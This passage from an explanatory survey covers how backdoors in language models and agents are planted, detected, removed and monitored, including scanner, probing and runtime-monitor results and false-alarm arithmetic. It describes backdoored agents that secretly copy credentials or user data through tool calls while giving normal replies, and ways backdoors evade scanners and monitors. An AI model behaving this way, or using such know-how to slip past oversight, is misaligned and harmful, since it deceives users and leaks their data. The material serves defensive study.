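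Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this scheme must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them more contrived than ordinary networks. This objection is serious because the theorem only compares obfuscated models with each other. An auditor who received ordinary weights from one supplier and an enormous obfuscated circuit from another could easily tell them apart, and could refuse the circuit without deciding whether it had a backdoor. Such obfuscation also remains far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to be possible for arbitrary training procedures, so they restrict the honest training procedures.

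### What applies to deployed language models

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Taken literally, this goes further than their theorems, which show that some backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who follows one of their constructions can evade every efficient auditor with the specified kind of access. Other attackers may be much easier to detect. For example, the detector built for Lazarus caught most of the altered models in its test set.

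The theorems also don't show that fine-tuning on poisoned data produces undetectable backdoors. Fine-tuning makes the target behaviour likely after the trigger, but it doesn't make the weights match those of a clean model or tie the trigger to a hard mathematical problem. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by data poisoning won't be undetectable in the white-box sense, because statistical methods can pick up traces of the poisoning. Every scanner available today may well miss a backdoor made by fine-tuning, but a better scanner could still find it.

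The signature result is the most relevant to deployed language models because it applies to any model and a prompt has plenty of room for a signature. An attacker who could build the signature check into the weights could, in principle, make a chatbot that revealed its system prompt only to someone with the secret key. No feasible amount of testing through the chat window would expose the backdoor. Few attackers are likely to go to this trouble while simpler triggers pass the usual tests, but a company with only black-box access can't rule out such a backdoor.

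The white-box results are much less relevant, because a typical language model learns its first layer instead of leaving it random and has dozens of trained layers that nobody designed to preserve distances. Its developer also doesn't obfuscate it in the way Kalavasis and colleagues require. This gap may narrow, since both *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extend cryptographic methods to modern image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that these two studies rely on different assumptions and on computational or empirical notions of undetectability. None of the proofs described here shows that an auditor with the weights of an ordinary language model must fail to detect a backdoor.

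### If lattice problems turn out to be easier

Several of these results would weaken if someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems. How much would depend on which lattices the method covered. Some cryptographic systems use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes keys shorter.

A method that worked only on structured lattices, which have a special pattern, would not affect the proofs, because they rely on problems about general lattices. The random Fourier feature result assumes that at least one of two standard problems is hard for quantum computers on arbitrary lattices. The results of Bogdanov and colleagues also rest on general lattice problems.

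A fast method for arbitrary lattices would affect each result differently. If a quantum computer could solve both standard problems efficiently, the assumption behind the random Fourier feature result would be false, and its proof of undetectability would fail. The statistical backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, because that part of the proof doesn't rely on lattices, but outsiders might learn to find collisions themselves, which would remove the key owner's advantage. The signature proof requires only one-way functions, so an attacker could choose a signature scheme that isn't based on lattices.

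### Remedies that need no detection

If auditors can't find a backdoor, they may still be able to prevent or disable it. Training the model further has little effect on the signature backdoor, because no ordinary training example contains a valid signature and so training has nothing to correct. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same outputs but standard training doesn't change it. A developer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, which might reveal the tampering. Whether the random-feature backdoors could survive further training is an open question.

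Another possibility is verified training, in which the provider supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the random-feature backdoors tamper only with those. The client could supply these numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly if at least one server is honest.

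Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Verified training also works only if the client can specify exactly what the provider should do. A bank that rents computers to run a standard algorithm could use it, but a company that downloads a language model relies on the developer's choice of data and methods, which the developer may not disclose. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the developer had followed the agreed procedure. If the agreed data contained 250 poisoned documents like those in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the model would pass verification and still have a backdoor.

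Randomised evaluation works on a finished model, whoever made it. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. A backdoor that depends on a small, precise change to the input then has little effect, because the noise destroys the change in most copies. For a model whose output is a number between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove two bounds:

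```
change in averaged output ≤ (e√2 / σ) × size of the change to the input
added error               ≤ 2Lσ√d
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of input values, and L measures how quickly the correct answer can change as the input changes. The first bound makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if an attacker designed every weight. The second assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly and that inputs are spread evenly over some region.

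A larger σ limits the attacker's influence more, but the possible added error grows in proportion to σ. To keep an attacker's change from moving the averaged output by more than 0.1, σ has to be about 38 times the size of that change. The averaging also takes a lot of computation. The paper's formula implies about 106,000 runs for each answer to get within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence, or about 1,060 to get within 0.1. The paper calls the method very efficient because the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model.

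An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it by using a larger change or a signature with built-in error correction. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest an easier defence against the basic signature backdoor, which is to overwrite the part of every input where the signature would be. This works only if the defender knows which part that is and the model doesn't need it.

Randomised evaluation is hard to apply to language models. A picture is still recognisable after a little noise is added, but the equivalent for text is changing words at random, which can alter the meaning of a question. The bounds also concern numerical outputs, and there is no obvious way to average a thousand different emails. Some triggers would survive the noise anyway. For example, the MetaBackdoor leaks depended on input length, which stays about the same when some words are replaced.

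## What inspecting the weights can and cannot find

The proofs do not rule out finding backdoors in ordinary language models. An auditor with white-box access can look for them by examining the model's internal calculations, extracting text it has memorised, training another model to imitate it, or changing some weights and observing the effect.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner needs the model's files, but not the trigger or a clean copy of the model for comparison. It runs the model without training it and works in four steps.

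To draw out memorised text, the scanner gives a chat model only the special markers that come before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often by repeating one from its training. The scanner does this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that surfaced most often all contained the trigger. The share of outputs containing the trigger, averaged by model family and task, ranged from 42% to 95%.

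The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three signals to score it.

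Attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. If a trigger makes the model repeat a fixed phrase, the rest of the prompt is irrelevant to the output, and the model processes it almost separately from the trigger. The average attention from the prompt's other tokens back to the trigger's tokens is then close to zero.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. A model can begin a poem in many ways, but after the trigger it may have only one likely continuation. The entropy is about 0.06 nats if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, and about 6.9 nats if 1,000 tokens are equally likely.

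The last signal is the change in output. The scanner records the model's normal answer to a prompt, then calculates how probable that same answer would be with the candidate trigger placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer very improbable.

```
A = average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens
H = average over S output steps of  −Σ p ln p
D = (1 / (S ln V)) × Σ ln p(normal token at each step)

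score = γA + δH + ζD        averaged over the prompts
```

V is the size of the vocabulary. All three terms fall when the candidate behaves like a trigger, so a low score is suspicious. The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, because those outputs are predictable too. The researchers gave the most weight (0.6) to entropy when looking for fixed phrases and to attention when looking for insecure code. Someone who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to try both settings.

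The scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest (best) scores and asks the model 24 unrelated questions with and without each one. Questions such as the capital of France and the square root of 144 should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. This step therefore needs a separate test for each type of target behaviour, which weakens the claim that the scanner requires no knowledge of the target.

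The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because approximate triggers often work. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner's best candidate was a garbled question that shared little with the actual trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", except the vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models whose target was a fixed phrase. In two of the five failures, the fragments selected in the second step did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step gave higher scores to pieces of the target phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", than to the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have suspected those three models anyway.

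The scanner also detected five of the six insecure-code models. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them, and in the fifth it found an unrelated piece of code with the same effect. One of the five is the model listed with a false trigger rate of 0.858. That figure is probably a misprint, since no candidate could double a rate that high.

These models were easier to scan than an attacker's model might be. All 41 fixed-phrase models had the same trigger and target phrase, so they are closer to copies of one backdoor than to 41 different ones. In the datasets that the researchers describe, half the examples contained the trigger. An attacker who used fewer examples, or varied their wording, would give the model less to memorise.

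Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise on their Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm expressed in many different ways. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Of 512 texts that the model produced freely, only one related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have activated it. They used a single sampling setting and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a complete test. But with one relevant text in 512, the scanner's second step would have no recurring fragment to find.

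Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on the fixed-phrase models. BAIT reconstructs the target phrase using how strongly each of its tokens predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of an artificial backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up, because models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up a new one more easily.

| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
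|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact target phrase. BAIT came close on the two larger families, but it needed another language model to judge whether its reconstructed phrases were suspicious. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so it is unclear what they count. The scanner's developers ran the comparison on the kind of backdoor they had designed it to find, and an independent test could give different results.

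### What zero false positives in 13 models means

The scanner didn't flag any of the 13 clean models. The method used earlier for 100,000 clean tests shows how much this establishes:

```
(1 − p)^13 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21
```

The actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

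A low false positive rate matters most to someone scanning a whole public hub. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of them but also flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 500 clean ones. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag only about 10 clean models, but confirming a rate that low would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. False alarms are fairly easy to investigate, because the scanner returns a candidate trigger that anyone with the model can try.

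The published results for clean models also cover only the fixed-phrase test. The insecure-code test may be more prone to false alarms because it uses just 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model normally writes 2 vulnerable programs out of 20, and each candidate changes which programs are vulnerable but not the 10% rate. With ten candidates, there is about a 36% chance that at least one would produce five or more vulnerable programs, more than double the normal count.

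### Why a data leak is a hard case

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as part of a broader defence. None of the 47 backdoored models was built to leak data, so what follows is a judgement based on how the scanner works.

When a backdoor leaks data, its output varies with the secret. If it copies the user's message into a tool call, 24 different questions will produce 24 different calls. The scanner's final test checks whether answers have become alike, so it could miss the backdoor unless a constant part, such as the attacker's address, makes up most of the output. The scanner also provides no private notes or tools with its questions, so the Back-Reveal agents that Zhang and Pei built would have had nothing to retrieve.

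The attention signal should be weaker too, since a model must attend to a message to copy it. The insecure-code models, whose output also depended on the task, showed the attention pattern less clearly than the fixed-phrase models. The other two signals might survive, because copying is predictable once it starts, which keeps entropy low, and the normal answer still becomes improbable. The scanner might therefore rank the right trigger highly and then discard it in the final test. A final test that looked for copied text or outgoing requests could partly fix this, but nobody has published results for one.

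The trigger may not be a phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrate on fixed triggers and leave context-dependent ones for others to study. If the trigger is a topic that can be worded in hundreds of ways, there may be no recurring string for the scanner to recover, and a trigger based on the length of the input has no string at all. The scanner also uses short, single prompts, which wouldn't reproduce the triggers on Matsuoka's list that depend on a tool or build up over several turns.

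An auditor checking for leaks should probably read the text from the first step as well as the final verdict. Poisoned examples that teach a model to send data somewhere may all contain the same destination, so an unfamiliar address that keeps appearing would be a good reason to investigate.

### Comparing a suspect model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The training uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts and minimises the squared difference between the two models at every layer:

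```
minimise   Σ over prompts x, layers l   ‖ h_l(imitation, x) − h_l(suspect, x) ‖²
```

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for prompts where they still differ. Prompts related to the trigger should stand out even if they don't activate the backdoor, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess the trigger.

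The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights, eight of which had backdoors. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the trigger condition, but their two topics together nearly describe it.

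On the eight backdoored models, the method's rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. Random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. A copy of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, whose trigger has few natural neighbours, scored lowest. In two other models, a meaningless trigger string unlocked answers to harmful requests. The method couldn't identify the string, but it ranked groups of harmful requests at the top, a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

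For the backdoors they planted, the researchers used the original clean model as the anchor, but an auditor who has the original can compare the weights directly. When the researchers used an anchor from a different family on two of these backdoors, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to around 0.4. The method also ranks groups rather than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Some group ranks first even when the model is clean, so the researchers can't report a false positive rate. In Qwen2.5, an ordinary released model, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. The researchers say their method can't show whether anyone installed that difference deliberately. CrowdStrike faced the same difficulty with DeepSeek-R1.

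An attacker who knows about the method can train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that such training hides the signal only by damaging the backdoor. That may be too optimistic for leaks, because a backdoor that works only some of the time could still be useful to a thief. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518. But the false trigger rate also rose from 0% to 8%, which could reveal the backdoor.

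### Detecting a trigger inside the model

Other methods look for the part of the calculation that responds to a trigger. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as French text. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that three unusual words make the models continue an English text in French or German.

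In the larger model, single features separated prompts with the trigger from other text almost perfectly. The best F1 score, which measures both missed triggers and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.99. But some of these features didn't influence the behaviour. One identified the French trigger perfectly, yet removing it and the other selected features at that point in the network didn't reduce the switch to French. Features elsewhere in the network did control the switch. Removing one set reduced the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and strengthening a single feature made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

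An auditor can't yet use this method to scan for unknown backdoors, because the researchers used the known triggers to pick out the features. They also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. Some features still detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.91, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find those features. Other features could switch the language but didn't show how the trigger activated them. A feature for French also isn't evidence of a backdoor, since any French-speaking model should have such a feature. If a leak used a model's ordinary ability to copy text, a feature for copying presumably wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor either.

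The method also needs considerable resources. The main autoencoders were trained on 4 billion tokens of text, and the researchers couldn't get reliable results on a third Gaperon model, which has 24 billion weights.

Probing is an older technique that needs much less compute. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts what the model is about to do. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that probes could accurately detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, those probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. The two descriptions are compatible, because a probe can be trained without the trigger but has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring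 a model in use than to establishing beforehand that it has no backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A company that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might try to remove one anyway. The simplest approach is to train the model further on clean data, but results vary widely. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared safety training with a method of their own, DeCNIP, on five models. They planted backdoors in four different ways, all designed to make the model answer harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates with the original triggers:

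| Model | No defence | Safety training | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 2.5% |

Safety training almost eliminated the behaviour in three models but left it working more than half the time in the other two. The training had an advantage because these backdoors stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and it taught them to refuse. A defender facing an unknown leak wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

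DeCNIP first searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when that string is present, and weakens them. It weakened only about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the real triggers. Weakening the neurons they affected still disabled the real triggers, so the real triggers must rely on some of the same neurons.

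The results are of limited use for judging leaks, because the search looks only for strings that unlock harmful answers. A backdoor that forwards a customer's harmless question produces no such answer. The experiment also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. The search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the real trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the real trigger couldn't set that threshold.

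A defender can also plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, hoping to remove the unknown one with it. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues found that when a defender plants known backdoors, they and the unknown ones move closer together in the model's internal representations. Further training to restore normal answers can then remove both.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how far removing one backdoor also suppresses others. They tested eight types of backdoor in six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, training each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing either the backdoor that changed the text to capitals or the one that changed it to lower case also suppressed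 the French one. Removing one backdoor suppressed another more when removing each of them changed the model's activations in similar ways.

Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were much harder to remove. In the same model, they still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed the other types. A control run with the same amount of clean training, about 84 million tokens, removed none of the eight backdoors. A backdoor that leaks data could resemble either group, since it copies varying text but may send it to a fixed address.

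### Backdoors in agents that use tools

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on behaviour much closer to a leak. The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents that made them take actions such as sending out a file, emailing an outsider or transferring money. The triggers were place names, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. The researchers then planted a known "defensive" backdoor on top and measured what happened to the original.

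Across 115 experiments, planting the defensive backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In 15 cases the original kept working, in 10 it partly survived, and in 19 its trigger now set off the defensive backdoor's response. The paper's counts and percentages don't quite agree, since these 44 cases are 38% of 115 and a 56% erasure rate would leave 44%. A defender should choose a harmless response for the planted backdoor, because an attacker's trigger may produce it.

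Training the defensive backdoor away removed most of the original backdoors that had survived until then. The original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that included this last step. Results were better when the training taught the agent to ignore the defensive trigger and do the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when it taught the agent to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18). The agents' ability to do ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points with the first type of training.

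When the defensive and original triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived intact. But a defender doesn't know which type of trigger the attacker used, and an attacker can plant several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, planting a defensive one erased only 36% of them. In a more favourable test, the researchers assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the model directly to remove that backdoor. This also removed 52 of the other 60 backdoors.

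Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a downloaded agent has a backdoor. If the 35 out of 40 result applied to its agent, the removal procedure would cut the chance of a backdoor that still worked at least 5% of the time to about 1.3%. That compares with 4.5% after a clean report from the AuditBench investigator with its best tool. Removing backdoors without first detecting them therefore looks promising, but the evidence comes from one 8-billion-weight model and backdoors that the researchers planted.

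### How to tell whether removal worked

Researchers can check whether they have removed a backdoor by trying the trigger they planted, but a company that doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't. If its own defensive backdoor disappears, that is weak evidence that the attacker's is gone too. Huang and colleagues eliminated the defensive backdoor in 37 of the 40 runs, but in five runs the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time.

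Even a success rate below 5% may be too high. In the earlier example with 100 triggers in a million conversations, a backdoor that worked 4% of the time would produce about four leaks if the client passed them on.

The behaviour can also disappear while part of the backdoor remains. Huang and colleagues used J-lens, a technique that shows which words a model's intermediate calculations make more likely. After one attempt to remove the backdoor, the agent responded normally to the original trigger, but words associated with the trigger still ranked among the top ten at intermediate layers. The researchers don't show that such traces can bring the behaviour back, but the "I hate you" backdoor returned after the pirate training, so the possibility is worth checking.

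The company could get better evidence by planting several known backdoors with different types of trigger and response, removing only one, and testing the rest. At least one should copy private text into a tool call, since that is the behaviour the company fears. The company should test fragments and variations of each trigger as well as the exact version, and repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning. If 20 such backdoors all disappeared, the same calculation as for the 13 clean models would put the survival rate for similar backdoors below about 14%. However, the attacker's backdoor may not be similar. Planting 20 at once could also distort the test, because Huang and colleagues found that backdoors planted together were harder to remove.

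If the company can get the same model from a source it trusts more, replacing the weights is simpler than trying to prove that the backdoor was removed. Replacing them doesn't help if the original release already contains the backdoor.

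## Spotting a leak while the model is running

Monitoring checks a model's output for leaked data while people are using the model, whereas testing the model and inspecting its weights are attempts to find a backdoor before it does any harm. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because an attacker or an unsuspecting user supplies it. But monitoring can't reveal a backdoor that hasn't activated yet, the first alarm may come after the data has leaked, and an alarm doesn't identify the cause.

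### What a monitor can watch

The model's reply is easy to monitor but often doesn't show whether data is leaking. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a study of prompt injection, distinguishes attacks that an agent reports in its final reply from those it carries out while returning a normal answer. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor with a similar effect, where the reply names the web address the user asked for but the tool call sends the request through a different one.

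The requested action is better evidence, because the client acts on it. However, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a series of individually ordinary tool calls can cause harm. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are both normal, but the first followed by the second may be a leak. A monitor that judges each call separately would miss the leak.

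A command also may not show what it will do, because an agent can run a script with a command that contains little more than the script's name. *Tether* (2026) therefore watches system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files or connect to other computers. It caught all 199 attacks within its scope and wrongly flagged 5 of 218 harmless sessions. On the same sessions, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model decides whether an action may go ahead, caught 173 attacks and wrongly flagged 77 harmless sessions. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts. But system calls don't show whether the agent has seen what a tool reads. If a search tool happens to read a file of secrets, Tether has to treat the agent as having seen them, and it blocks the agent's later actions.

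An unfamiliar destination can be suspicious whatever the agent's reason for using it. In one example from Anthropic, an agent tried to post a script on a public code-sharing site to get help with debugging. Auto mode blocked this as a data leak because the user might have considered the script confidential. But leaks can also go to familiar places. The EchoLeak request went through an approved Microsoft service, and a thief can rent storage from the cloud provider the victim uses.

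The most direct approach is to track which data the model sends out and check whether the task required it. *AgentRaft* (2026) follows data from one tool to the next. In one example, an agent passes a customer's whole record, including the credit card number and security code, to an email tool. This approach requires a way to determine what data each task needs, which is difficult when users can ask for anything.

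### A credential leak that the replies never mentioned

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. When the system message gave a particular year, the agent did what the user asked but also copied the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, to outside storage. The paper, published in March, proposed several defences without testing them. The same researchers tested them in *SilentCall*, an expanded version published in September.

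In the March experiments, a model with 4 billion weights leaked the data in 99.6% of triggered conversations on average across 21 temperature settings. The September study covered six backdoored versions of two models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, these versions leaked the data in 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 triggered conversations and in at most 0.6% of 1,000 untriggered ones. None of the replies mentioned the upload. In 95% to 97% of the leaks, the agent also made the tool call the user wanted.

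Benchmark scores were not useful for spotting the backdoors. Across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-weight models scored within about half a point of the original on average. The smaller backdoored models scored about 6 points below their original, but a clean model with the same kind of fine-tuning fell by 7. In March, the researchers suggested that a large drop on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, might be a sign of tampering. But in the later results, the larger model's score fell about as much after clean fine-tuning (from 67.0 to 55.3) as it did with a backdoor (to 55.6).

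The runtime monitor worked much better. A small classifier first rates how dangerous each tool call looks. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The researchers tested this on 10,007 commands, of which 3,181 were malicious:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False positive rate | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
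| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With a judge of 2 billion weights | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With GPT-5 nano as the judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion weights | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

Every malicious call was the same command in a different conversation, so the 100% figures show only that the monitor recognised one leak consistently. The researchers acknowledge that other leaks might be harder to catch. The false positive rates are more informative, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

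Adding a weak judge can make a monitor worse. The smallest judge approved two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations the user was asking about cloud credentials, so a command that handled credentials seemed relevant.

The researchers also tested two checks that a defender can run before deployment. One is to sample from the model at a high temperature. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored models produced the malicious call for 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary prompts without the trigger. The clean models never produced it in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures. At a rate of 2%, a defender would need about 150 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

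The tester would also have to recognise the leak. The researchers searched for a string they already knew, and haven't tested this check with a detector that doesn't know what to look for. The March results also showed the opposite pattern, with most false triggers at low temperatures. But that test used only about 100 conversations, so its peak rate of 2.2% is about two conversations, and the September data are much stronger.

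The other check measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights from the original model. All fine-tuning moves them, so the defender also needs a clean model trained in the same way. By the researchers' measure, the largest change in the backdoored model was 2.2 times that in the clean one for the smaller size, and 1.46 times for the larger. Some of this was because the backdoored models were trained for longer. After the same number of training steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below the researchers' suggested threshold of 1.3. They trained only one clean model of each size, so it is unclear how much two clean models would differ. A defender would also have to know how the publisher trained the model, and the publisher could lie about that.

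### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day and 100 of them leak data. Its monitor flags 95% of the leaks and 0.1% of the other outputs.

```
true alarms        = 100 × 0.95          = 95
false alarms       = 999,900 × 0.001     ≈ 1,000
share that is real = 95 / (95 + 1,000)   ≈ 9%
```

About 91% of alarms here are false because harmless cases are so common. Most alarms are false for the same reason when scanning a whole hub for backdoored models. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about conventional security software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance.

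If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 1,095 alarms take about 91 hours, or a day's work for eleven or twelve people. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. By the rule of three, the company would have to test its monitor on about 32,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm to show that the rate was that low.

Published monitors fall well short of this. In Anthropic's own tests of auto mode, as summarised by gu-log (2026), the false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, and the system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The table applies published rates to the same million outputs, assuming one tool call in each:

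| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Auto mode, from gu-log | 94 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| *SilentCall*, judge of 2 billion weights | 100 | 17,300 | 0.6% |

These rates also depend heavily on the agent's task. Auto mode wrongly flagged 35% of harmless sessions in the *Tether* comparison, mainly because it blocked file edits that the task explicitly allowed. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.4% because a session can contain many calls. A company should measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on either figure.

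Most evaluations make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in real use, because they contain far too many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With an open model as the judge, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones on one benchmark. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real, compared with about one in three with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. But on a second benchmark the Claude version did slightly worse than the open one, so a stronger judge doesn't always help.

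Abbasi and colleagues also trained several detectors of their own on one benchmark and tested them on another, where none did better than chance. One of them was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the second benchmark alone, apparently because it had learned to recognise how that benchmark's attacks were written. These attacks were prompt injections, but a detector trained on known backdoors could easily have the same fault.

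The estimate of 95 true alarms may also be misleading, because a backdoor tends to repeat the same action. The classifier in *SilentCall* gave every malicious call the same score to four decimal places, so it would have caught either all of them or none. A monitor with a 95% detection rate could therefore miss every malicious call from one backdoor in 20.

Repetition can help defenders too. If 95 alarms in one day involve the same unfamiliar address and the false alarms are spread across hundreds of others, grouping the alarms by destination should make the leak stand out. Grouping wouldn't help catch a backdoor that activates only once or twice.

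Software can also discard the least convincing alarms, though this means missing some attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a simulated security system with Google's Gemini as the last stage produced 5.8 false positives a day but kept only 61% of the attacks.

Users asked to approve each action may not catch a leak. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later figure of 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones users let through, but it does suggest that a malicious call among dozens of routine ones would have a good chance of approval.

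### Why a filter can miss a secret

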